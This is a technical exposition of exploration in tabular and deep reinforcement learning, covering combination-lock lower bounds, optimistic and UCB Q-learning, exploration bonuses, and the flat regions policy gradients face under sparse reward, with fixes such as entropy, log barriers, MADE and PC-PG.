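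Misleading rewards do less damage under softmax exploration than under ε-greedy if they are small compared with the temperature τ. At τ = 0.1, the agent chooses the correct first action with probability 0.475 despite the decoy reward of 0.01, and the penalties in DeepSea with N = 20 lengthen the wait by only 5%. At τ = 0.001, the same decoy reduces the probability to 0.00005.

The same insensitivity slows softmax after the first success. Suppose a backward pass with α = 1/2 has just set the correct entries to 1/2 in state 20, 1/4 in state 19 and so on, down to 2^−20 in state 1. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 opens the lock in the next episode with probability 0.36. The entries in the first ten states barely affect a softmax agent at τ = 0.1, whose chance of opening the lock is about one in 105,000. That chance improves as further visits raise the early entries.

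Programmers often reduce ε over time, so that the agent explores early and exploits later. On the plain lock with random ties, this has no effect before the first reward, because greedy and exploratory actions are equally random. With the decoy, it greatly delays the first reward. If ε is 1/k in episode k, the agent takes the correct first action about ½ ln N times in N episodes, and each of these attempts opens the rest of the lock with probability 2^−19. For an even chance of success, N must have more than 300,000 digits. If two steps have such decoys, the chance of success in episode k falls as 1/k². The sum of these chances is finite, so the agent may never open the lock.

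*SARSA* differs from Q-learning in that its update uses the entry for the action the agent actually takes next instead of the maximum. This makes no difference while all entries are zero, and Jin and colleagues include SARSA in their argument. SARSA carries the reward back slightly more slowly, because an update passes on the reward only if the next action is also correct, which happens in 95% of cases at ε = 0.1.

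This is compatible with the convergence theorem of Watkins and Dayan, which doesn't bound the time to converge. Szita and Lőrincz (2008), in *The many faces of optimism*, note that SARSA also converges if exploration is reduced on a suitable schedule, but that the exploration time can still be exponential in the number of states. Chang and Bansal prove convergence for undiscounted tasks in which every policy eventually reaches a terminal state. The lock is such a task if the episode ends at the first mistake, so their algorithm is certain to solve it eventually, but if ties are broken at random, the first success still takes 2^H episodes on average.

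### The assumptions behind the bound

The argument relies on both the starting values and the rewards being zero. If the entries started at 1, a failed attempt would lower the entry for the action tried, making untried actions look better. A small penalty for each action can have the same effect on a table of zeros, and Koenig and Simmons's learner reaches its goal in O(n³) steps this way. The companion paper, *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, presents this as a correction to earlier work that had found such learning exponential, since a simple change to the task representation or the starting values makes it tractable.

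The correction doesn't apply to every task, because Koenig and Simmons assume that the agent can get from any state to any other and that its task ends only at a goal. Suppose instead that each action on the lock carries a penalty of 0.01 and that a wrong action ends the episode. Opening the 20-step lock then gives a return of 0.8, and failing immediately gives −0.01. After the agent has explored the first two or three states, continuing appears to give a lower return than failing at once, so the greedy action in state 1 is the wrong one. The penalty now has the same effect as the one in DeepSea.

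The exponential bound also requires that the learner receive no reward before reaching the goal. Whitehead studied a learner with an outside critic who sometimes rewards an optimal action or penalises any other. If the critic responds at each step with probability p, the learner needs at most about kSb/p steps, where k is the depth, S the number of states and b the number of actions. This upper bound is a hundred times larger when the critic responds to one step in a hundred than when it responds to every step, but it is still polynomial.

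The lower bound also requires that the exploratory noise not depend on how often the agent has tried each action. Q-learning that counts these tries and adds a bonus for rarely tried actions is not subject to the bound, although it uses the same table and nearly the same update.

Finally, every episode must begin at the start of the lock. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) uses a recorded solution to remove this condition on a lock of the same kind. Training begins one step before the reward, where a single correct action is enough. Once the agent learns that step, episodes begin one state earlier, and so on back to the start. The running time grows quadratically with the length of the lock, while training from the usual start takes exponential time. With 20 steps and two actions, the agent needs about two attempts at each new state, or about 40 episodes. The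 method requires a demonstration and a simulator that can place the agent in any state along it.

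## The same Q-learning with an exploration bonus

Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration needs about a million episodes to open the two-action, 20-step lock. If every entry in the Q-table starts at 1 instead of 0, the same update rule opens the lock within 21 episodes. The agent doesn't need to take random actions to explore, and it still stores only the table.

### Starting the table at 1

Suppose that a wrong action ends the episode and that the agent always takes the action with the largest entry, breaking ties at random. The correct action in state 7 earns 0 and leads to state 8, whose largest entry is 1, so its entry doesn't change:

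Q ← (1 − α) · 1 + α [ 0 + 1 ] = 1.

A wrong action also earns 0, but nothing follows it, so its entry falls:

Q ← (1 − α) · 1 + α [ 0 + 0 ] = 1 − α.

From then on, the correct action has the larger entry in that state, and the agent never repeats the mistake. Each failure therefore rules out one wrong action, as it did for the earlier learner that recorded the result of every action. The same limit of H(A − 1) + 1 episodes applies. The average is about half that, or 11 episodes for the 20-step lock, because the agent often tries the correct action first.

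Here the table itself records failures, since any action with an entry below 1 has failed. The agent also doesn't need to propagate the reward back to the start after its first success, because the correct entries already have their true value of 1.

Starting values are *optimistic* if no entry is below the true optimal value. With such a table, a misleading reward does little harm. The decoy reward of 0.01 for a wrong first action made ε-greedy ten times slower than uniform guessing, but here it wastes only one episode. The starting values must be high enough, however. If one lock gives a reward of 0.25, another gives 1 and all entries start at 0.2, the agent may open the lock with the smaller reward first and never try the other.

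In the original lock, a wrong action leads to a failed state where the agent stays until the episode ends. The entries for that state also start at 1, so the agent first has to learn that the state gives no reward. With α = 1, every episode without reward still lowers at least one entry from 1 to 0. This happens when the agent moves to a state whose entries are all 0 or reaches the last step without reward, because the entry for the action it just took then drops. The 20-step lock has 58 entries that can drop, so the agent succeeds by episode 59.

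This argument covers any deterministic tabular task with a single reward of 1 at the end. In DeepSea, the grid from the earlier sections, the Q-table has N(N + 1) entries, and the N entries on the path to the treasure never drop. If moving right carries no penalty, an optimistic agent therefore fails at most N² times. For N = 20, that is at most 400 failures, while random exploration takes about a million episodes on average.

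### A penalty for every action

High starting values are not enough on tasks that have no time limit and let the agent undo its moves. If moves give no reward and there is no discounting, an agent that steps back and forth keeps updating its entries to 0 + 1, which is their starting value. The table never changes, so the agent moves at random, as it would with a table of zeros.

The penalty of −1 per action that Koenig and Simmons used solves this problem. With a learning rate of 1, the update is

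Q(s, a) ← −1 + maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′),

so −Q(s, a) is an estimate of the number of moves to the goal. A table of zeros is optimistic here because it places the goal zero moves away. Each pass through familiar states raises their estimated distance until an untried action looks better.

Discounting can have the same effect as penalties. Suppose reaching the goal earns 1, every entry starts at 1 and each update multiplies the next state's value by γ. Each entry then equals γ^d, where d is the corresponding distance estimate in the version with penalties, so both agents make the same choices until they first reach the goal. If the entries start at 0, multiplying by γ leaves them at 0 and the search can take exponentially long.

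One of Koenig and Simmons's examples shows how large the difference can be. The states are numbered 1 to n, with the goal at n. In state i, one action leads to state i + 1, and the others lead back to each of the earlier states. For a random agent, the average number of steps tᵢ from state i to state i + 1 satisfies

tᵢ = i · tᵢ₋₁ + 1, with t₁ = 1.

This grows like a factorial, and for n = 20 the trip takes 2.2 × 10^17 steps on average. Koenig and Simmons used this example to prove that their learner's O(n³) worst-case bound cannot be improved. An unlucky learner tries every backward action before the forward one and has to return each time, which takes at least (n³ − n)/6 steps in total, or 1,330 for n = 20.

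Storing a map of where each action leads can still help. Koenig and Simmons also considered a learner that tries new actions in the same order as Q-learning but takes the shortest known route to each one. On one family of tasks, with 101 states, Q-learning can need at least 62,475 steps, while the learner with the map needs at most 3,974. The gap widens as the number of states grows, but both counts are polynomial in that number.

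### When actions have random outcomes

The arguments so far assume that an action always has the same result. Suppose instead that the correct action on the lock fails at random one time in ten. With α = 1, the first failure sets the action's entry to 0, the same as for a wrong action. Averaging over many attempts would reduce the effect of each failure, but also that of the optimistic starting value. After a run of bad results, a good action can look worse than a mediocre one, and a greedy agent never corrects the estimate because it doesn't try the action again.

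Strehl, Li and colleagues (2006), in *PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, solved this with *delayed Q-learning*, the first model-free algorithm with a polynomial guarantee. They called an algorithm model-free if it uses less memory than storing the transition probabilities would take, which is on the order of S²A numbers. Delayed Q-learning starts every entry in its table at 1/(1−γ), the highest possible value, and always acts greedily. It waits until it has m samples for a state and action, then averages their m targets, adds a small margin ε₁ and replaces the old entry only if the result is at least ε₁ lower. The averaging and the margin keep the table optimistic with high probability. Because every change lowers an entry by at least ε₁, no entry can change more than 1/((1−γ)ε₁) times.

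The agent then acts within ε of optimally at all but about

SA / ((1−γ)⁸ ε⁴)

steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound grows in proportion to the number of states, whereas the best earlier guarantees, all for model-based algorithms, grew with its square. Its dependence on the horizon is much worse: for a discounted horizon of 100, the factor 1/(1−γ)⁸ alone is 10^16.

### Q-learning with upper confidence bounds

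Jin and colleagues obtained a much better guarantee while updating the table after every step. Their algorithm starts every entry at H, the largest possible total when each reward is at most 1, and always takes the action with the largest entry. It also counts how many times, t, the agent has taken action a in state s at step h. The update is

Qₕ(s, a) ← (1 − αₜ) Qₕ(s, a) + αₜ [ r + Vₕ₊₁(s′) + bₜ ],

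with

- learning rate αₜ = (H + 1)/(H + t),
- exploration bonus bₜ = c √(H³ι / t),
- next-state value Vₕ₊₁(s′) = the smaller of H and maxₐ′ Qₕ₊₁(s′, a′).

Here c is a constant and ι = log(SAT/p), where T is the total number of steps and p is the probability that the guarantee fails. Besides the table itself, the algorithm stores only a few integers per entry.

The learning rate determines how quickly old, overly optimistic targets lose their influence. For example, suppose a path has 20 steps with no reward and no choices, there is no bonus, and every entry starts at 1. The true values are all 0. In the first episode, only the entry for the last step falls to 0, because the update for every other step uses the next step's value, which is still 1 at that point.

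If α is always 1, the correction moves back one step per episode and reaches the first step in episode 20. If αₜ = 1/t, each entry is the plain average of all its past targets, including the early wrong ones. After t visits, the entry for step 19 is 1/t, and each earlier entry averages the errors of the entry after it. The first entry takes about 190 million episodes to fall to 1/2, and this number grows exponentially with the path's length. With Jin and colleagues' rate, it takes 32 episodes.

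Their rate puts most of the weight on recent visits. For H = 20, the last 50 of 1,000 visits have about two-thirds of the weight, and the first 500 have less than a millionth. An error in the next step's value therefore grows by a factor of at most 1 + 1/H when it moves back one step, and by a factor of less than e (about 2.72) over H steps. A constant rate of 1 would pass on corrections even faster but would not average out any noise.

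The bonus covers the remaining noise. Each target can vary by up to H, and the learning rate effectively averages over about t/H recent visits. The random error is therefore about H/√(t/H) = √(H³/t), which is the form of the bonus. At the first visit α₁ = 1, so the update erases the starting value of H, and only the bonus keeps the estimate optimistic. With probability at least 1 − p, no entry ever falls below its true optimal value.

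The regret in each episode is then at most the amount by which the table overestimates the value of the agent's policy. This overestimate comes mainly from the bonuses along the agent's path, which shrink as the visit counts grow. Their total is largest when the agent visits all states and actions equally often, which gives a regret bound of order √(H⁴SATι).

Jin and colleagues also analysed a second bonus, which depends on how much the next state's value has actually varied. The first bonus, named after Hoeffding's inequality, is set for the largest possible variation at every step. The second, named after Bernstein's, uses the fact that the variances over an episode add up to order H², not H³. This reduces the main term to √(H³SATι), but adds a term of order √(H⁹S³A³) · ι² that does not depend on T. For a problem the size of the 20-step lock, the added term is larger than the main one until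 about 10^11 steps, even ignoring the logarithmic factors.

No algorithm can guarantee regret below order √(H²SAT). Q-learning is therefore within a factor of H of the best possible with the first bonus, and within a factor of √H with the second once T is large enough. The next table converts the bound for the first bonus into episodes for ε = 1/2, two actions and H + 1 states, ignoring constants and logarithms. The last column gives the number of episodes any algorithm needs on the hardest problems of this size.

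| Horizon H | Random actions on the lock, 2^H | Optimistic table on the lock, at most H + 1 | Q-learning with the first bonus, SAH⁵/ε² | Any algorithm, worst case, SAH³/ε² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.05 million | 21 | 540 million | 1.3 million |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 51 | 130 billion | 51 million |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 101 | 8.1 trillion | 808 million |

Like the MVP formula in the first section, the guarantee for the bonus looks poor on short tasks partly because it covers the worst case, but also because the bonus really is conservative. An entry can't fall below the cap of H until the agent has visited it about c²Hι times. For H = 20 and c = 1, this is several hundred visits per action, although one would be enough on the deterministic lock.

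*ReversedQ* measures how much such caution hurts the performance of RandomizedQ, a model-free algorithm that explores by randomising its value estimates instead of adding a bonus. RandomizedQ has a regret bound of the same order as Q-learning with the first bonus, ignoring logarithms, and starts its values at twice the largest possible return. Halving the starting values raised its score on a five-step lock from 10% to 47%, where 0% is random play and 100% is optimal play. Adding faster and backward updates raised the score to 79%. The paper does not prove that the regret bound still holds with these changes.

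### Querying a simulator

The original table of zeros also works if the agent doesn't have to reach a state to try an action there. Suppose a simulator returns the result of every action in every state of the 20-step lock, and Q-learning with α = 1 updates all entries at once. After the first round, the entry for the correct action in state 20 is 1. After the second round, the entry for the correct action in state 19 is also 1, and after 20 rounds the whole code is in the table. With 21 states and two actions, this takes 840 draws.

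For discounted tabular problems in general, Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, proved that plain Q-learning with a simulator needs at most about

SA / ((1−γ)⁴ ε²)

draws to estimate every entry to within ε. This matches, up to logarithmic factors, the lower bound for plain Q-learning from the first section. The guarantee holds for a suitable constant learning rate and for the rate 1/(1 + (1−γ)t), which gives recent targets more weight than 1/t does. An older guarantee for the rate 1/t, which they list for comparison, contains the factor 2^(1/(1−γ)). A poor learning rate can therefore make Q-learning exponentially slow even when exploration isn't an obstacle.

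### Few chances to change the policy

An exploration bonus helps only if the agent can change its behaviour as it learns. The optimistic agent on the lock may need to do so after each of its H(A − 1) failures. If many agents play in parallel and their policies are updated only occasionally, every algorithm, model-based or model-free, can again need exponentially many samples.

*The Horizon Threshold in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reward-Free Exploration* (Barnea, Levy and Mansour, 2026) studies this setting, in which learning takes place in ρ phases. In each phase, m agents play one episode each with policies fixed in advance, and the algorithm sees their results only after the phase ends. The agents receive no rewards. They must learn the transitions well enough to find a near-optimal policy for any reward function specified later.

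The hard problem is again a combination lock with a hidden code. A single phase requires at least order A^(H−1) agents. This case is close to the setting of Xiao and colleagues in an earlier section, where a policy chosen in advance collects all the data.

Each additional phase can start from the part of the key that the agents have already found, and m agents extend it by about log m / log A steps. For ρ phases, Barnea and colleagues proved that the algorithm needs at least order

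A^((H−1)/ρ) / ρ

agents per phase. For ten actions and 100 steps, this is about 10^99 agents with one phase and 800 million with ten, ignoring constants.

With H phases, a polynomial number of agents is enough. Barnea and colleagues' algorithm learns the transitions one step at a time. In each phase, it uses the transitions learned for earlier steps to send agents to every state they can reach with reasonable probability, where they try each action. It needs about S⁶H⁶A/ε² agents per phase on general tabular problems. On the lock, ten agents per phase would be enough, because they could repeat the known part of the key and each try a different action at the next step. After 100 phases, or 1,000 episodes, the entire key would be known.

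The change between the two regimes is gradual. An algorithm can treat two consecutive steps with A actions each as one step with A² actions, which halves the number of phases and requires only about A times as many agents. The required number of agents becomes exponential when the number of phases is much smaller than H.

### From tables to neural networks

A bonus based on visit counts is of little use when the states are images, since an agent may never see exactly the same image twice. One well-known example is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must also get past several hazards to reach a key before scoring any points. Deep-learning methods therefore replace the count with another measure of novelty. For example, random network distillation (RND) trains one neural network to predict the output of a second network with fixed random weights. The prediction error is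 large in unfamiliar states and shrinks with repeated visits, so the agent can use it as an extra reward.

Such methods have not replaced ε-greedy. Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026), in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, write that most work still uses undirected exploration. They suggest one reason is that a novelty reward raises an action's value only after the agent has taken it and found something new, so it gives the agent no reason to take an action for the first time. In Jin and colleagues' algorithm, the starting value of H provides that reason, but a neural network doesn't automatically assign high values to actions it has never seen.

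One alternative is to keep several complete value estimates and act on one at a time. Bootstrapped DQN does this, and adds random terms to the estimates so that some untried actions look attractive. Wahab and colleagues consider it harder to use because it changes the whole learning algorithm and may need many estimates.

Their own method adds a bonus directly to the value estimate when the agent chooses an action. It starts with several random neural networks f, each of which assigns a number to every state and action. For each network, the method defines an artificial reward,

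f(s, a) − γ f(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action that the current policy takes in s′. When these rewards are added up along an episode, all terms but the first cancel, so the true value function for this reward is f itself. A second network learns that value function from experience in the same way as the agent learns its real values. Because the correct answer is known, the method can compute the error for any action, including one the agent has never taken. The largest error across the networks is the bonus. It tends to be high for untried actions and can shrink to zero as learning proceeds.

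In Wahab and colleagues' experiments, this method outperformed bootstrapped DQN, RND and another novelty-reward method on several classic exploration tasks. They also ran it on Atari games. Unlike the tabular algorithms, it works with images, but it lacks their guarantee. The proof that its bonus can reach zero assumes that the second network learns its target, and Wahab and colleagues note that value learning with neural networks can get stuck or diverge.

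## Policy gradients when the reward is out of reach

A policy-gradient method can learn something about the whole code from a single success, because it adjusts the action probabilities at every step of an episode at once instead of filling in a table of values backwards from the reward. It can still take exponentially long on the lock, because its gradient is proportional to its current probability of success.

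### The gradient on the lock

Suppose the policy for a lock with H steps and two actions has one parameter θₕ for each step. At step h, it takes the correct action with probability

pₕ = 1 / (1 + exp(−θₕ)).

This is the sigmoid function, the two-action case of softmax, and it equals 1/2 at θₕ = 0. The agent earns 1 only if all H actions are correct, so its expected reward J is the product p₁ p₂ ⋯ p_H. The derivative of pₕ with respect to θₕ is pₕ(1 − pₕ), which gives

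∂J/∂θₕ = J (1 − pₕ).

If every probability is 1/2, then J is 2^−H and each derivative is 2^−(H+1). They are all positive, so the gradient points in the right direction, but it is extremely small.

*Gradient flow* is an idealised form of gradient ascent with infinitely small steps, in which the parameters change at a rate equal to the gradient. On the lock all the probabilities stay equal, and their common value p obeys

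dp/dt = p^(H+1) (1 − p)².

Starting from p = 1/2, the flow takes about 4 · 2^H / H units of time to escape the flat region. The factor of 1/H appears because the H probabilities rise together. For gradient ascent with a small step size η, the number of updates is approximately this time divided by η.

| Horizon H | Derivative in each parameter at p = 1/2 | Time until J = 1/2 | Average episodes to first reward |
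|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9 × 10^−4 | 580 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 4.8 × 10^−7 | 237,000 | 1.05 million |
| 50 | 4.4 × 10^−16 | 9.4 × 10^13 | 1.1 × 10^15 |

Nearly all of this time passes without visible progress. On the 20-step lock, the success probability takes almost 237,000 time units to rise from one in a million to 1%, and then only about 240 more to reach 50%.

In *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) found the same pattern in a task with continuous actions. Their agent chooses a sequence of velocities and earns a large reward only if it ends close to a target. They solved the average learning dynamics of REINFORCE and found that the learning time grows exponentially with the square of the initial distance from the target. By their formula, an agent that starts six target widths away takes about 120,000 times as long to learn as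 one that starts three widths away, counting the spread of the exploration noise as part of the width.

The number of time steps hardly affects the learning time in their model, unlike in the lock, because velocities add up and a later move can make up for an earlier one. The learning time does grow exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions, all of which the agent has to get right together. The steps of a lock are like these dimensions, because no later action can make up for a wrong one.

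An agent that learns from episodes doesn't have the exact gradient. If it did, it could use a large step size to make up for a gradient that points in the right direction but is very small. On the 20-step lock, one exact-gradient update with a step size of ten million would raise the success probability from one in a million to 84%.

### No reward, no update

After an episode with total reward R, REINFORCE estimates the derivative with respect to θₕ as R(1 − pₕ) if the agent took the correct action at step h, −R pₕ if it took the wrong one, and 0 if it never reached step h. If R is 0, every estimate is 0, so the parameters don't change, whatever the step size.

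The gradient estimate is still right on average. For the uniform policy on the 20-step lock, every component of the estimate is 1/2 in about one of every 1.05 million episodes and 0 in the rest, which averages to the 4.8 × 10^−7 in the table. But a batch of 1,000 episodes gives an estimate of zero 99.9% of the time. The policy doesn't change before the first success, so the earlier guessing bound applies.

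After that, REINFORCE can learn much faster than the Q-learning agent, which needed another million episodes to propagate the reward back to the start. With a step size of 1, the first success raises every pₕ from 0.5 to 0.62. The next success takes about 13,000 episodes on average, the one after that about 1,050, and the next about 220. Almost all the episodes therefore come before the first reward. With a smaller step size, each success raises pₕ by less. At η = 0.01, the agent needs about 24 million episodes before it opens the lock half the time.

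*Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) gives a general bound on the policy gradient that shrinks with the probability of receiving any reward. It assumes that this probability is small under every stochastic policy. On the lock, the probability is small under early policies but not under one that has nearly learned the code. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) applies the guessing argument to a hidden string of H bits, a case that matters for training language models.

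### A flat region on a four-action chain

The best-known theorem about this failure concerns exact gradients. In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) considered a chain of H + 2 states, s₀ to s_{H+1}. The agent always starts in s₀, which leads to s₁. From each of the next H states, one of four actions leads one state forward and the other three lead one state back. In the last state, the agent stays forever and earns a reward of 1 at every step. The discount factor is γ = H/(H + 1), so the discounted horizon is H + 1. The policy's parameters are the action probabilities themselves.

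Now suppose that the forward action has probability below 1/4 in every state. Proposition 4.1 establishes two facts about any such policy:

- For every k up to H/(40 log 2H) − 1, the k-th derivative of its value has norm at most (1/3)^(H/4).
- Its value is below the optimum by at least (H + 1)/8, minus a term that shrinks exponentially with H.

For H = 1,000, the first and second derivatives of the policy's value are at most about 5 × 10^−120, while that value is at least 125 below the optimum.

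The condition on the probabilities is easy to meet, because under any starting policy at least one of the four actions in each state has probability 1/4 or less. If that action leads forward in each state, the starting policy is in the flat region or on its edge.

The proof expresses the value in terms of visits. Let M(a, b) be the expected discounted number of visits to state b for an agent that starts in state a. The value of s₀ is then M(0, H + 1). Because most moves go backwards, M(a, b) shrinks by a constant factor α for each additional state between a and b. Agarwal and colleagues show that α can be taken as √(1/3), or about 0.58. If θₕ is the probability of moving forward in state h, then

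∂M(0, H+1)/∂θₕ = γ M(0, h) [ M(h+1, H+1) − M(h−1, H+1) ].

Changing the policy at state h affects the value only if the agent reaches h and then continues to the end of the chain. The distance to h and the distance from h to the end add up to almost the whole chain, so each product contains nearly H factors of α, wherever h is.

Each further derivative splits one of these trips in two. The k-th derivative is a sum of at most 2^k k! products, and each product contains at least H − 2k factors of α. As long as k is small compared with H/log H, these factors outweigh the number of products and the powers of the discounted horizon.

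The constant 40 is conservative, and the stated range of derivatives includes the gradient itself only when H is at least about 560. The proof's intermediate bound is useful on shorter chains. At H = 100, it limits every first derivative to about 2 × 10^−18, while the best policy has a value of about 37.

The proposition bounds the size of the gradient, which implies that gradient ascent needs exponentially many updates for ordinary step sizes. If every forward probability starts at 1/5, gradient ascent must raise at least one of them by 0.05 to leave the region. With step size η, this takes at least 0.05 · 3^(H/4)/η updates.

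Methods for escaping *saddle points* don't help here. At a saddle point the gradient is zero but the function still curves upwards in some direction, and these methods use that curvature to escape. On the chain, the second derivatives and many of the higher ones are exponentially small too. A method that stops once the slope and upward curvature are both small would stop at the starting policy. Agarwal and colleagues add that numbers this small may cause numerical instability even when a computer calculates the derivatives exactly. An agent that estimates the derivatives from episodes will almost always get zero, as on the lock.

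The lower bound of Agarwal and colleagues applies to methods that search for a policy with a small gradient, and they stress that it is not information-theoretic. Algorithms designed to explore solve the same chain with polynomially many samples. The first were E³, by Kearns and Singh, and R-max, by Brafman and Tennenholtz. Both estimate the transitions and plan routes to states they have not yet visited often.

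### When a small gradient means a good policy

A small gradient can mean that the policy is nearly optimal or that the agent rarely visits the states where it could improve. Agarwal and colleagues distinguish the two cases with an inequality called *gradient domination*:

V\*(s₀) − V^π(s₀) ≤ D · G.

Here G is the largest improvement that the gradient predicts for a switch from π to any other policy. D is the *distribution mismatch coefficient*, the largest ratio, over all states, of an optimal policy's discounted visit frequency to that of π. If D is moderate, a policy with a small gradient must be close to optimal.

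The inequality comes from comparing two weighted sums. The *advantage* of an action is its Q-value minus the value of the state. The gap between π and an optimal policy is the sum of the advantages under π of the optimal policy's actions, weighted by how often the optimal policy visits each state. The gradient contains the same advantages but weights them by how often π visits each state. Replacing one set of weights with the other loosens the bound by at most a factor of D.

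On the four-action chain, Agarwal and colleagues state that D is at least of order 4^H for every policy in the flat region. This is the reciprocal of (1/4)^H, the probability of going forward H times in a row. However, the agent can also step back and try again. If the forward probability is p everywhere, D therefore grows as ((1 − p)/p)^H, apart from polynomial factors, like the waiting times on the earlier chains. This growth is 4^H at p = 1/5 and closer to 3^H as p approaches 1/4. D is exponential in H in either case, so the gradient can be tiny even when the gap is large.

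Starting episodes in many different states removes the problem. Suppose each episode on the 20-step lock begins in one of the 20 states, chosen uniformly at random. An agent that tosses a coin at every step then earns the reward in about one episode in 20, and the derivative for the last step is 0.025 instead of 4.8 × 10^−7. Once the agent has learned that step, the one before it becomes easy to learn, as in the demonstration-based training described earlier.

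If μ(s) is the probability that an episode starts in state s, D is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest ratio between the optimal policy's visits to a state and μ(s). Writing D_μ for that largest ratio, Agarwal and colleagues proved that *projected gradient ascent* finds a policy within ε of the best after order

D_μ² SA / ((1 − γ)⁶ ε²)

updates with exact gradients. This algorithm changes the action probabilities directly and, after each step, moves them to the nearest valid probabilities. The resulting policy is near-optimal from the original start as well, because one policy can be optimal from every state at once. If every episode starts in s₀, D_μ is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

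For the chain with H = 100, a uniform start over all states and ε = 1, the bound is about 4 × 10^19 updates, including its constant factor. This is far too large to be a useful prediction, but the bound grows polynomially with H. A uniform start also requires a simulator or some other way to place the agent in any state. Even with such a start, softmax policies can learn slowly for a different reason, covered in the next section.

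The *natural policy gradient* doesn't need a covering start when its gradients are exact. It rescales the gradient to cancel the visit frequencies, so a softmax parameter changes in proportion to the advantage of its action, however rarely the agent visits the state. Agarwal and colleagues proved that it needs at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates, about 20,400 on the chain with H = 100 and ε = 1. But the agent must know the advantages in states it almost never reaches. If it has to estimate them from its own episodes, it again needs exponentially many episodes.

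### Baselines and entropy

Most policy-gradient programs subtract a *baseline*, usually an estimate of the state's value, from the reward before each update. This reduces the noise in the updates but, as Vastola and Rajan note, doesn't change their average. On the lock, an estimate learned from failed episodes is 0, so subtracting it has no effect. If the baseline starts at another value, failed episodes do change the parameters, but these changes average to zero and don't favour the correct action.

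Another common remedy is to add a multiple of the policy's *entropy* to the objective. The entropy in state s, −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), is largest when all actions are equally likely, so the extra term discourages the policy from settling on one action too early.

An entropy term does help against misleading rewards. Suppose again that a wrong first action on the 20-step lock earns 0.01. Without an entropy term, REINFORCE with a step size of 1 lowers the probability of the correct first action to roughly 100/t after t episodes, and an even chance of opening the lock at least once requires at least 10^1500 episodes. With an entropy term of weight 0.01 for each step, the probability settles at 0.27, and the first success takes about two million episodes on average.

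The entropy term pulls the policy towards uniform choice, however, and uniform choice is what makes the lock hard. It can even stop the slow progress of the exact gradient. On the plain 20-step lock with the same weight, the two forces on each parameter balance when

p^19 = 0.01 θ.

Starting from θ = 0, gradient ascent stops at θ = 0.00019, where the policy still opens the lock about once in a million episodes. The entropy term creates a local maximum there, on what would otherwise be a very gentle upward slope. The objective at that point is about 0.14, compared with almost 1 for a policy that reliably enters the correct code, but the agent would have to be right about 80% of the time at every step before the reward outweighed the entropy.

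If the objective weights the entropy in each state by how often the agent visits it, the local maximum disappears, but the derivative for the last step still starts at 4.8 × 10^−7.

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that entropy regularization makes exact softmax policy gradients converge faster. The distance from the optimum of the regularized objective shrinks like e^(−Ct), for some constant C > 0, rather than 1/t. Chen, Šiška and Szpruch (2026), in *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs*, extended this exponential rate to problems with continuous states and actions. Neither result rules out exponentially slow learning on the lock, because C can be exponentially small in H.

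Agarwal and colleagues replaced entropy with a *log barrier*, which adds a multiple of the average of log π(a | s) to the objective. This average falls towards minus infinity as any action's probability approaches zero, whereas entropy stays bounded. With the barrier, softmax policy gradient needs a number of exact updates that is only polynomial in S, A, the discounted horizon, 1/ε and D_μ. The barrier keeps every action reasonably likely in every state, but it can't make distant states likely, so the guarantee again requires a starting distribution that covers the states. They left open whether entropy could achieve a similar polynomial rate and conjectured that it might not.

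### Adding exploration to the objective

Entropy and the log barrier spread out the *actions* within each state. To reach a distant reward, the agent needs to spread out the *states* it visits. Zhang, Rashidinejad and colleagues (2021), in *MADE*, designed an objective for this. In its simplest form, it adds a multiple of

Σ √d(s, a),

where d(s, a) is the discounted share of time that the agent spends taking action a in state s. The slope of the square root is 1/(2√d), which is 1 when d is 0.25 and 50 when d is 0.0001. Extra visits to a rarely visited state therefore count for much more than extra visits to a familiar one.

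Zhang and colleagues tested this on the four-action chain with H = 8, using exact gradients to eliminate estimation noise. Plain gradient ascent was very slow. Adding the square-root term quickly led to an optimal policy and appeared to work better than entropy or the log barrier. The test shows that the term improves the slope on a short chain, but it does not show how the number of updates grows with H.

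The full method, MADE, divides d by the average visit share of all earlier policies, so it rewards visits to states that those policies rarely reached. Zhang and colleagues proved that it converges, but their theorem assumes one routine that finds a near-optimal policy for any reward and another that measures how often a policy visits each state. The theorem's guarantee covers the number of calls to these routines, not the number of episodes an agent would need to carry them out.

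Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues (2020), in *PC-PG*, gave a policy-gradient algorithm with a polynomial bound on samples that needs only episodes from a fixed start. Their algorithm, policy cover-policy gradient (PC-PG), builds a covering start distribution as it learns. It keeps every policy it has trained, starting with the uniform one, and calls this collection the *policy cover*. Each round has four steps:

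1. The algorithm estimates how often the policies in the cover visit each state and action, taken together.
2. It gives a bonus of 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible total reward, to state-action pairs that the cover rarely visits.
3. It trains a new policy by natural policy gradient on the reward plus the bonus. To start a training run, it picks an old policy at random, follows it from s₀ and stops after a random number of steps. The policy in training then takes over.
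4. It adds the new policy to the cover.

The old policies serve the purpose of a simulator by taking the agent to states from which it can learn. On the two-action lock, 1,000 episodes of the uniform policy visit state 8 about eight times. The bonus rewards the next policy for going to the edge of the region these episodes reach and trying the actions that the first policy rarely took. Later rounds can start from there, so the agent can get a useful gradient before it has guessed the whole code.

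Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues proved that, for tabular problems, Policy Cover-Policy Gradient (PC-PG) needs a number of samples polynomial in the numbers of states S and actions A, the discounted horizon and 1/ε. In their comparison, ordinary and natural policy gradients both need exponentially many samples when starting from a single state. PC-PG has to store all its earlier policies to achieve its polynomial guarantee.

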